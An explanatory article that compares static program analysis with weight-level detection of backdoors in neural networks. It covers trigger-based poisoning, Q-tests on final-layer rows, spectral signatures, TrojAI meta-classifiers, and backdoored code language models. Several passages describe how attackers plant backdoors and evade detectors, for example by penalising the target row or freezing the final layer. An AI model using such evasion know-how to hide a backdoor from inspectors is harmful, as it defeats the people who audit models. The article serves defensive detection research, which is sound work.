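# Weight-level analysis of neural networks as a counterpart to static program analysis

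## What static analysis does for programs and what weights offer instead

Static program analysis checks a computer program for faults without running it. A tool reads the source code, follows the paths that execution could take, and reports places where something may go wrong. Similarly, weight-level analysis tries to determine from a neural network's weights whether the network has some defect, without running it on its ordinary task. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training, and a trained network consists mostly of them. A network can have from a few thousand to many billions of weights.

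Most research on weight-level analysis concerns one defect, the backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. Static analysis of programs is much older, and its users know fairly well what it finds and how much effort it takes, so it is a useful standard of comparison.

### A bug pattern in source code

The following lines of C are a simplified version of code from a Linux device driver.

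```c
1  int write_port(struct tty *tty) {
2      struct port *info = tty->driver_data;
3      if (!tty)
4          return 0;
5      ...
```

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no usable address. Line 2 reads data through the pointer `tty`, so the program can crash there if `tty` is null. Line 3 checks whether `tty` is null, but that check needs to come before line 2.

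Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, built a checker that finds this pattern. For every pointer, it keeps a set of facts that the code implies. At line 1 the set for `tty` is empty. Line 2 adds "not null", since a programmer who follows a pointer must take it to be valid. Line 3 implies that the pointer could be null or not null, since otherwise the test would have no purpose. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the tool reports an error. The test may be superfluous or the code may be able to crash, but the tool can report the error without determining which, and nobody has to specify beforehand what the driver should do. Programmers had copied this faulty driver code into twenty places. On Linux 2.4.7 the checker found 102 bugs of this kind, with 4 false alarms. A second checker, for code that finds that a pointer is null and then follows it anyway, found 79 bugs,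 with 26 false alarms.

The pattern can create security holes as well as crashes. In 2009 a Linux networking function used a pointer before checking whether it was null. The compiler deleted the check because the code had already followed the pointer, as a commenter explains in Arch Linux's *FS#15556* (2009). Local users could exploit the flaw to gain privileges, according to *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). MITRE maintains a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), that lists recurring weaknesses like this one by name and number.

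"Never follow a null pointer" holds in every C program. Other rules hold in one program only, such as "lock A protects variable B", and often nobody has written them down. Engler and colleagues inferred such rules from frequency. If a rule could apply in n places and the code obeys it in e of them, they compute

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

with p₀ usually set at 0.9, and look first at the exceptions to the rules with the highest z. A rule that holds in 999 places out of 1,000 scores about 10.4, and its one exception is very probably a bug. A rule that holds in 3 places out of 4 scores −1 and may well be a coincidence. A good deal of weight-level analysis rests on the same idea. Nobody knows what a given weight ought to be, so the analyst looks for the one that deviates from the rest.

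### Missed bugs and false alarms

Engler's group turned its research tool into a commercial product, Coverity, which Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. The tool matches patterns along program paths, such as a `lock()` with no `unlock()` after it. It is designed to find as many real errors as possible with few false reports, not to prove that errors are absent. When a construct produced too many false reports, the developers let the tool skip it, and in extreme cases it skipped entire files. Their first law of bug finding is "No Check = No Bug", meaning that the tool may report no errors in a piece of code only because it never checked that code. About 700 customers had licensed the product by the end of 2009, so many people found these limits acceptable.

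A sound analyser offers a different one. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, define soundness in this context as the ability to detect every possible error of some class. To get there the analyser has to cover all executions of the program, which it cannot do one by one, so it over-approximates: it computes a set of behaviours that is certain to include the real ones and will usually include some that never happen. Suppose that an analyser tracks only the range of each variable, and has established that x lies between 0 and 10. For x − x it computes a range from −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0. If the program then uses the result as a position in an array, the analyser warns of a negative position that can never occur. A sound null-pointer analysis has the same trouble. As *Gradual Program Analysis for Null Pointers* (2021) explains,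 it may not miss a single real fault, so it has to be conservative and flag some harmless lines too. (The same arithmetic on ranges gives guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, computed from its weights.)

Static analysis can give very strong guarantees. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page from ENS, the Paris university behind the tool. The software was 132,000 lines of C, and the proof took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. Flight-control code is unusually disciplined, though. In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues call sound analysis indispensable for safety-critical embedded systems, but find that many industrial users elsewhere rely on shallow, syntactic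 checks.

Most practical tools fall between the two. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto, gives the example of `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs any text as code. An otherwise careful analyser will often treat `eval` as if it did nothing, because allowing for everything it might do would produce too many warnings. The manifesto's authors knew of no realistic whole-program tool without deliberate gaps like this.

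Static analysis is also limited in principle. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Analysers are still useful because the theorem does not rule out tools that may miss some faults, raise some false alarms or return "don't know", and such tools can find hundreds of real bugs.

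### Weights and backdoors

In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a second list of numbers b (the biases), and sets negative results to zero. The result is the input of the next layer. Each row of W determines how strongly one neuron responds to each input. Training adjusts the entries of W and b in small steps until the outputs fit the examples.

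The weight file contains the shape of the network and a great many numbers, but it lacks most of what a code checker relies on. Engler and colleagues made heavy use of hints they call latent specifications, such as function names that contain "lock" or "free", or a call to `panic`, after which execution stops and further warnings make no sense. Programmers include these hints because other people have to read the code, whereas a weight matrix, which nobody has to read, contains none.

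So researchers have mostly studied a defect that they can plant themselves. A backdoor, or trojan, lies dormant until its trigger appears in the input, where the trigger may be a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. A model with a planted backdoor is a poisoned model, and one without is a clean model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 published defences, describe the attacker as having two aims at once, good performance on ordinary inputs and reliable misbehaviour on inputs with the trigger. One of the earliest attacks pastes a small white square into a picture. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, write this as

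x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where x is the picture, p is the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere; ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker adds some pictures of this kind to the training data and gives them all the same false label. A stop sign with the white square becomes, say, a speed limit. Training on the mixture teaches the network both the task and the exception. Other attackers leave the labels correct, or skip training altogether and edit the weights.

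Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor activates. If the model reads 970 of 1,000 stop signs with the square as speed limits, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, hardly changes. Ordinary testing therefore misses backdoors, which is why researchers began looking for them in the weights.

There is some reason to expect a trace there. Yu and colleagues work it out for the last layer of an image classifier, which gives each class i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Here h is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the picture, wᵢ is the row of weights for class i, and the highest score wins. The trigger shifts h by some amount δ. For the attacker's target class t to beat every other class j by a margin Δ, the weights have to satisfy

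(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

The first term reflects the real content of the picture and usually counts against the target, so the other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can do this by making w_t longer, changing a few of its entries, or raising b_t. Which of these happens depends on the data, the architecture and the attack. Yu and colleagues use this variation to explain why detectors that rely on a single statistic can be unstable. The earlier layers may also produce a δ so large that the last layer needs no unusual weights.

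A backdoor is also hard to identify because it is a learned association of the same kind as the legitimate ones, whereas the inconsistency in using a pointer before checking it for null is visible in the code itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, point out that a network that keeps misclassifying some category may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network nobody tampered with, add to the confusion because they look much like triggers from the outside. The programme's evaluators tried to keep the cases apart by training their test models to high accuracy and some robustness, but false alarms from plain misclassification remained a problem throughout. The labels "clean" and "poisoned"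 describe how someone made the model, which a detector has to infer from the finished model.

### What the inspector has and what the inspector runs

The usual setting for this work is post-training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines this as a setting in which the attacker has the training data and algorithm and supplies a finished model, while the defender can read the model's parameters but does not have the training data. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository or buys one from a vendor is in the defender's position. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed use this setting, compared with 33% that intervene during training.

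Researchers differ on whether to assume that the defender also has a few clean examples of the task. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption. Yu and colleagues study a setting they call "data-free", where the defender has neither samples of the model's own data nor similar data as a substitute.

What a method runs is a separate matter, and here it helps to sort the methods into three groups.

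| What the inspector runs | What the inspector looks at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The numbers in the model file | Statistics of the last layer's weights; a classifier that takes such statistics as input |
| Artificial inputs only | The model's responses to noise or to specially made patterns | Litmus patterns; random numbers fed into the last layers |
| Real data | The model's responses to genuine examples | Recording which neurons respond to clean pictures; many forms of trigger inversion |

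Litmus patterns are artificial inputs, optimised so that a model's response to them shows whether the model is poisoned. Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that activates a suspected backdoor. Some versions start from noise, so they belong in the middle row.

Only the top row is static analysis in the strict sense. Writers often use "weight-level", "weight analysis" or "data-free" for methods in several rows. Yu and colleagues, for example, put a method that reads final-layer weights in the same data-free group as litmus patterns, which require running the model. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also counts litmus patterns as data-free, which is reasonable with respect to data, but readers can easily take it to mean that the model isn't run. HTell, the detector that Yu and colleagues propose, runs parts of the network and never reads the weights.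 It first passes noise images through the earlier layers to choose what kind of random numbers to use. It then feeds such numbers into the network's last layers, called the head, and checks whether the head assigns suspiciously many of them to one class.

Reese and colleagues define weight analysis as needing no inference on any input, which matches the top row exactly. Their chapter on it nevertheless includes the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the network's error, which can't be computed without inputs. It also includes a classifier that can take neuron activations as well as weight matrices. The methods are no worse for this, but a result under the heading "weight analysis" may have needed more than the model file, so it is worth checking what each method needs before comparing it with another.

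### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each model a score, with higher scores for more suspicious models. The most common measure of how well the scores work is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one. The poisoned model scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

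TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues recount that the teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and clipping extreme ones instead of improving detection. The programme switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

AUC leaves out the threshold, which a user has to pick. Yu and colleagues report that, at one threshold, HTell flags 99.03% of more than 6,000 poisoned models and 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones. If one model in a thousand in a repository is poisoned, a scan of a thousand models will almost always catch the poisoned one, but it will also raise about 21 false alarms. That is a worse ratio of false to true alarms than the null-pointer checkers had on Linux.

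### Singular values and the order of neurons

Inspectors often compute the singular values of a weight matrix, which they can do without running the network. In two dimensions, multiplying all inputs of length 1 by the matrix produces an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes, largest first. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along each of its principal directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Singular values of 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 2, while 3 and 0.5 give 1.03, because nearly all the stretching happens in one direction. These measures are of interest because a trigger that pushes every input towards the same class might plausibly add one strong direction to a matrix.

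Singular values have a second advantage, related to the order of neurons. The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with no biases. W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, one row per neuron, and W₂ holds the weights from them to the output. The second version swaps the two hidden neurons.

```
             original          swapped

W1           1    2            3   -1
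             3   -1            1    2

W2           4    5            5    4
```

For the input (1, 1), the original hidden neurons compute 3 and 2, and the output is 4·3 + 5·2 = 22. In the swapped network they compute 2 and 3, and the output is 5·2 + 4·3 = 22. The two networks agree on every other input too, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. The swap changes every entry of both matrices without changing the function, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function, and a layer of 512 has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

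The weight in row 5, column 17 of one model therefore has no particular relation to the weight in the same position of another model trained separately, and comparing the two files entry by entry is close to meaningless. An attacker can also shuffle the neurons without changing the model's output. Inspectors get around this by sorting the weights before comparing them, designing classifiers that ignore order, or using quantities that order cannot affect, such as the mean, the maximum or the singular values. Both versions of W₁ above have singular values of about 3.19 and 2.19.

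Reese and colleagues use "eigenvalues" and "singular values" interchangeably and attribute this invariance to eigenvalues, but it belongs to singular values. Swapping the hidden neurons changes the eigenvalues of W₁ from about 2.65 and −2.65 to a pair of complex numbers. Eigenvalues stay the same only if rows and columns move together, whereas swapping hidden neurons moves the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next.

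The problem largely goes away when two models have a common ancestor. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, usually changes the weights only a little and leaves the neurons in place, so an inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. The TrojAI evaluators therefore trained their test models from scratch whenever feasible, each from a different random start.

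## Outlier tests on a single model's weights

An inspector who has a model but no earlier version of it can compare the model's parts with each other. The final layer of an image classifier suits this well because each row of weights does the same job, computing the score for one class. A row that differs sharply from the others may belong to a backdoor's target class.

### Why the target row should grow

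Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, start from how training changes the final layer. For each training picture, the final layer turns the features z from the earlier layers into a probability ŷᵢ for each class i. Training then adjusts the row Wᵢ:

change in Wᵢ = η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here yᵢ is 1 for the picture's labelled class and 0 for every other class, and η is a small step size. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for the rest, so the update adds a small multiple of the picture's features z to the labelled class's row and subtracts a small multiple from each of the other rows. Suppose there are three classes, z = (2, 0, 1), the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the label is class 1, and η is 0.1. Row 1 changes by (0.10, 0, 0.05), row 2 by (−0.06, 0, −0.03) and row 3 by (−0.04, 0, −0.02).

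Most image classifiers set negative numbers to zero just before the final layer, an operation called ReLU, so z has no negative entries. Each update therefore raises the sum of the weights in the labelled class's row and lowers the sums of the other rows. In a clean model, a row's sum rises only on pictures of its own class, but in a poisoned model the target row's sum also rises on triggered pictures of every other class, because they carry the target's label. A small patch leaves most of a stop sign visible, so many stop-sign features still reach the final layer, and training adds them to the target row. The same happens with yield signs and speed limits. Fields and colleagues therefore expect the target row's average weight to end up higher than those of the other rows.

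The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Each clean picture of another class also slightly reduces the target row, and the derivation doesn't show how these losses balance against the gains. The argument also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of any class.

### Dixon's Q-test on the row sums

To decide whether the largest row is an outlier, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a standard way to find a single bad measurement in a small sample. The inspector adds up the weights in each row, sorts the sums, and computes

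Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

A model with five classes might have row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.4. The gap between the two largest sums is 2.2 and the range is 2.5, so Q = 2.2/2.5 = 0.88. For five numbers the critical value is 0.710 at 95% confidence and 0.821 at 99%, so the test flags the model, with the fifth class as the likely target. If the last sum were 1.4 instead, Q would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the model would pass. Fields and colleagues use row averages, which give the same Q because all rows have the same length.

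The calculation doesn't run any part of the network and takes a fraction of a millisecond. The published critical values assume that the numbers are normally distributed, but the row sums of a real network may not be. For most of their results, Fields and colleagues instead chose thresholds based on the scores of models they already knew to be clean or poisoned.

### Detection rates

The main test used 174 poisoned and 502 clean models from TrojAI, with architectures that included ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and VGG. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 2% to 50%. Some triggers were small single-colour polygons, and others were Instagram filters that change the whole picture.

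For polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the poisoned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The paper's headline claim of 98% detection comes from this result. For filters, which were harder to detect, the text reports 2% missed at a false-alarm rate of 9%. This is probably an error, because the paper's own table gives 16.3% missed at that rate and shows that cutting the misses to 4.7% means flagging 44.6% of clean models. All these rates are also somewhat optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen using the same models they were tested on.

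Fields and colleagues also trained 20 clean and 40 poisoned models on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They varied the size of the patch from 2×2 to 12×12 pixels, as well as its position and the share of poisoned data, and Q separated the two groups completely. The target row stood out both for a class with 210 training examples and for one with 2,250, which suggests that the test does not merely pick out the class with the most examples. This was a possible explanation because poisoning usually adds examples to the target class.

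In TrojanNN, a subtler attack, the attacker finds influential neurons in an already trained model, computes a trigger that activates them, and retrains only the later layers. The target row was still a clear outlier in two face-recognition and two speech-recognition models.

Later tests on a wider range of models gave much worse results. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports a retest on 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean models, covering 12 architectures. The test caught 64% of the poisoned models and flagged 11% of the clean ones.

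| Training data | Classes | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 3 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 102 of 180 | 5 of 66 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 545 of 720 | 7 of 78 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 119 of 280 | 2 of 44 |

On MNIST the test flagged clean models more often than poisoned ones. The researchers were promoting a rival detector, so this result calls for some caution, but they had re-tuned the threshold for each pairing of architecture and dataset, which should have helped the older test. In a second benchmark from the same group, Yu and colleagues got 58% and 16%.

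The test often fails because of the model's architecture. With the same set of patch triggers, it detected all 72 poisoned GoogLeNets but none of the 72 poisoned PreactResNet-18s. According to Yu and colleagues, PreactResNet-18's features can be negative, so adding them to a row may not raise its sum. The test also detected only 1 of 32 poisoned VGG-16s on CIFAR-10, even though VGG-16's features are non-negative. The backdoor's effect may spread across the several fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16. Detection also depends on the attack. The test missed 38 of 44 models poisoned by LOTUS, which uses different triggers for different groups of images.

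### Attackers who know the test

Fields and colleagues also tried to evade their own test. They added a penalty to the training objective,

γ × (average weight of the target row − average weight of the whole layer)

where γ sets how strongly training avoids a high target row. With a large enough γ the row fell into line with the others. The attacker paid a modest price: accuracy on ordinary traffic signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also left a new trace, since many weights in the target row moved to nearly the same small negative value. This is easy to see in a plot, but the Q-test does not measure it.

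Freezing the final layer is a more thorough evasion. The attacker trains a clean model, fixes its final layer, and then trains only the earlier layers on poisoned data. The final layer is an exact copy of a clean one, so no statistic computed from it alone can reveal the backdoor. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports that this lowers attack success by 8 to 9 percentage points. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, attack success did not fall, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. An inspector can test an earlier layer instead, but its rows do not correspond to classes.

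### Spectral signatures in the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) apply an outlier test to training examples. The test is for a user who trains a network on data from an outside source and wants to find any poisoned examples.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run all the training examples with a given label through the network, and record each one's features R(xᵢ) at a late layer.
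3. Compute the average R̄ of these features and subtract it from each.
4. Stack the centred features into a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which they vary most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the user thinks possible.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

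Suppose one label has four clean examples with features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one poisoned example with features (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). After centring, the squares of the first coordinates add to 84 and those of the second to 4, so v points along the first axis. The clean examples score 1, 1, 9 and 9, and the poisoned one scores 64.

The method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average features of the clean and the poisoned examples, let ε be the poisoned share, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that projecting on v separates the groups if

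‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

More exactly, there is then a cut-off that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall below. This is because mixing the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between their averages. With 5% poisoned examples, the condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. The added variance is then at least 5.7σ², well above the σ² that either group has by itself, so v must point roughly along that line. With 1% poisoned examples, the required distance grows to about 24σ.

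Trained networks seem to provide this distance, at least for simple attacks. The trigger alone can predict the label, so we would expect training to amplify it. Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures marked with a coloured pixel, an X or an L. When they added marked cars labelled as cats, the average feature list hardly changed, but the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. Clean and poisoned pictures overlapped on simpler measures, such as the length of each feature list, and when the same method was applied to raw pixels.

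In 32 of 36 runs, removal left fewer than ten poisoned pictures. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut attack success from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to test whether a more varied class would hide the poison. Every run with pets as the target still removed all the poisoned pictures.

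Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to code models, where attacks reached 100% success with only 1% of the data poisoned. The method assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that an attacker who knows of such a defence can design the attack to violate that assumption. Adaptive-patch, for example, keeps the two sets of features close together. The row-average test still caught 43 of 44 Adaptive-patch models in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so an attack designed to avoid detection in the features can still be detectable in the weights.

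The spectral signatures method analyzes a matrix of features from training examples, not weights, though its use of a singular vector makes it easy to mistake for a weight test. The user needs those examples and has to run the network on all of them, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't do. Later methods apply the name and the idea to the singular values of the weights themselves. Some feed these values to trained classifiers, and others use them to examine adapters, the small add-on matrices people use to fine-tune language models.

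### What defeats a single-model test

The rows of a clean model already differ from each other, so an outlier test can detect a backdoor only if it stands out against those differences. In TrojanNN's age classifier, the attack raised the target row and lowered the others, as it did in the face and speech models, but the target row had started unusually low and so ended up inconspicuous. Fields and colleagues could see the shift only because they had a clean version of the model for comparison.

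There is some reason to expect regularity in clean models, because the final features of large networks tend to settle into a simple geometric arrangement, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, found that backdoors disrupt this arrangement across a variety of datasets and architectures, and used the disruption to remove backdoors. But Reese and colleagues point out that the amount of natural variation in the final layer differs between architectures and datasets, so they recommend setting the threshold from a large collection of clean and poisoned models. The inspector then needs a reference population, which makes the test much less appealing.

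DFBScanner, the rival detector in the retest above, computes up to 62 statistics of the final layer, including row lengths, biases and the angles between rows, and compares their profile with the average profile of clean models. It caught 97% of the same 1,200 poisoned models and flagged 1% of the clean ones, but it was configured using 160 clean and 864 poisoned models. It was also tested without a reference set, by comparing the models in a batch with each other. With three poisoned models hidden in each group of clean ones, it found 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean models. This method requires a batch of models, most of them clean.

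An outlier test can also miss a backdoor that has more than one target class. If an attacker plants two backdoors with different targets, the row sums might be 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 3.3 and 3.4. Q is then only 0.1/2.5 = 0.04, because the two outliers are close to each other. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to its neighbour, so class 1 becomes class 0 and class 2 becomes class 1. Every row takes in the features of one other class, so no row is expected to stand out. To detect these attacks, Yu and colleagues compared the whole profile of row averages with that of clean models. On CIFAR-10 this caught 49 of 50 SqueezeNets with all-to-all backdoors, but only 2 of 50 VGG-16s.

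Even with a single target class, the final layer may lack the pattern that Fields and colleagues describe. Clean-label attacks alter only pictures that already belong to the target class, so the target row doesn't collect features from all classes. Other attackers poison a general-purpose feature extractor, and the victim then trains the final layers on clean data. The row test detected 3 of 120 such models.

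The signature seems even harder to find in language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for it in poisoned versions of nine pretrained code models, fine-tuned to detect either vulnerable programs or pairs of snippets that do the same thing. The Q-test is useless with two classes, because the gap always equals the range and Q is always 1, so they compared the distributions of weights in the two rows by eye. They found no shift. They then froze everything except the classifier, so that only its weights could encode the backdoor, and still found no major shift, although the attacks they examined succeeded more than 60% of the time. They suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights, and that triggers such as a renamed variable need only a small change. The first explanation can't account for the models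 in which only the classifier could change. Another possible explanation is that language models usually produce features of both signs, so there is no reason to expect a shift in one direction.

Unlike those classifiers, which have a final-layer row for each class, a model that generates text has a row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and often has tens of thousands of them. Some of these rows will be unusual for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as how common the token is. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, there is no target row to find, because the output consists of ordinary tokens.

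## Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

An inspector can use a reference population of labelled models to train a classifier as well as to choose a threshold. The classifier can use hundreds of features computed from each model's weights to tell clean models from poisoned ones, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. It is called a meta-classifier because its inputs are other models. Its designer doesn't have to know in advance how a backdoor changes the weights, but does need many labelled models, which take a lot of computation to train. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, which trained thousands of these models.

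### The TrojAI test rounds

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in models, in 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. Contractors wrote the detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built the test models and ran the contest. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, published in January 2026, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. The models ranged from malware classifiers and simulated agents with only a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights.

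The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task, architectures and triggers. For each round the evaluators published a set of labelled training models and kept a test set, and usually a holdout set, on their own server. Teams submitted finished software, at most about once every 12 hours, and the server ran it without network access. The evaluators kept the test models private because the aim was automatic detection, and researchers could otherwise have examined the odd ones by hand. A team could still tune its detector to the test set by submitting repeatedly, so the evaluators used the holdout set to check for this. Over time they published fewer training models, from 1,000 in the round of June 2020 to 11 in a language-model round of October 2024.

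### Weight statistics and decision trees

One of the contractors, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, built a pipeline that summarises each layer by a list of statistics. For example, the small matrix W₁ used earlier, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), has a smallest weight of −1, a largest weight of 3, a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.48. Its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is √15 ≈ 3.87. Its singular values, 3.19 and 2.19, give a stable rank of 15/10.19 ≈ 1.47 and a condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) of 1.46.

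The full list also includes skewness, entropy and several other norms. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image models, stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, which the pipeline has to flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening the array give different singular values, so the inspector has to use the same one for every model.

The statistics then go into a random forest or a set of boosted trees. A decision tree sorts models by a series of threshold tests, such as whether the largest weight in layer 4 exceeds 0.8, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. A random forest trains many trees on random subsets of the models and features and averages their predictions. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each on the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods can use combinations of features that are individually weak predictors.

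In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the norms of a model's weights contain some information about whether it is poisoned. They tested norms because they guessed that poisoned models have larger weights, since they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, an image-classification round, the average Frobenius norm of each ResNet did no better than chance, because the clean and poisoned models overlapped almost completely. But a random forest given the norm of each layer's weights separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. Huster and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this result.

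With a longer list of features, ICSI's pipeline did much better in most rounds:

| Round | Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
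| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

TrojAI stopped ranking by cross-entropy, but that column is still useful for judging a detector's probabilities. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of being poisoned has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. In round 18 the pipeline scored 0.97, which is worse, even though it ranked the models better than chance. It must have been confidently wrong about some of them, so a user would have done better to assume 50% for every model than to rely on its probabilities.

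Some of the rounds with high scores were fairly easy. The record for round 12, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, describes 120 training models, half of them poisoned, that classify PDF files as malware or harmless. The files for that round average only about 170 kilobytes per model. Going by the dates, round 18 was the network-traffic round of early 2024. Its models average about 60 megabytes, and its first version included only 48 training models. Either the larger models or the smaller training set could have contributed to the drop.

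The pipeline also takes little compute. It processed all the models in round 12 in about ten minutes. Round 13 took 34 hours, mostly because the pipeline extracted many features and computed singular values for many large arrays.

### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues treated every weight as a feature, so that a model with 10 million weights becomes a point in a space of 10 million dimensions. They then tested whether a flat boundary could separate the clean models from the poisoned ones. Because the features match up only between models of the same architecture, the method trains a separate classifier for each architecture.

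In the steps below, a tensor is one array of weights, such as the matrix of one layer, and Tⱼ is the j-th tensor of a model.

1. Flatten the model's M tensors into one long list in a fixed order, x = Flatten(T₁, …, T_M).
2. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights: Tⱼ ← Tⱼ − Tⱼʳᵉᶠ.
3. Divide each tensor by its own standard deviation: Tⱼ ← Tⱼ / StdDev(Tⱼ).
4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, measure its AUC on models left out of the training, and keep the 25 best tensors.
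5. For each remaining weight k, compute σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|, where AUCₖ is the AUC of a detector that uses only that weight. Keep the 1,000 weights with the highest σₖ.
6. Fit a logistic regression to these 1,000 weights.

Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the reference model does not by itself help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. It helps when combined with step 3. Suppose the reference weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), and two poisoned models end up at (0.51, −0.20, 0.08) and (0.52, −0.20, 0.06), the second after longer training. Their differences from the reference are (0.01, 0, −0.02) and (0.02, 0, −0.04). Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (0.80, 0, −1.60) for both, so the classifier's input keeps the direction of the change but not its size. Without the subtraction, the pretrained weights would largely determine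 the standard deviation, and the change would barely affect the classifier's input.

Steps 4 and 5 shorten the list. A language model may have an embedding table with 20 million weights and a normalisation layer with 64, and the 64 may be more informative. Picking tensors first keeps the embedding table from crowding them out. The formula for σₖ treats an AUC of 0.1 the same as one of 0.9, because a weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.

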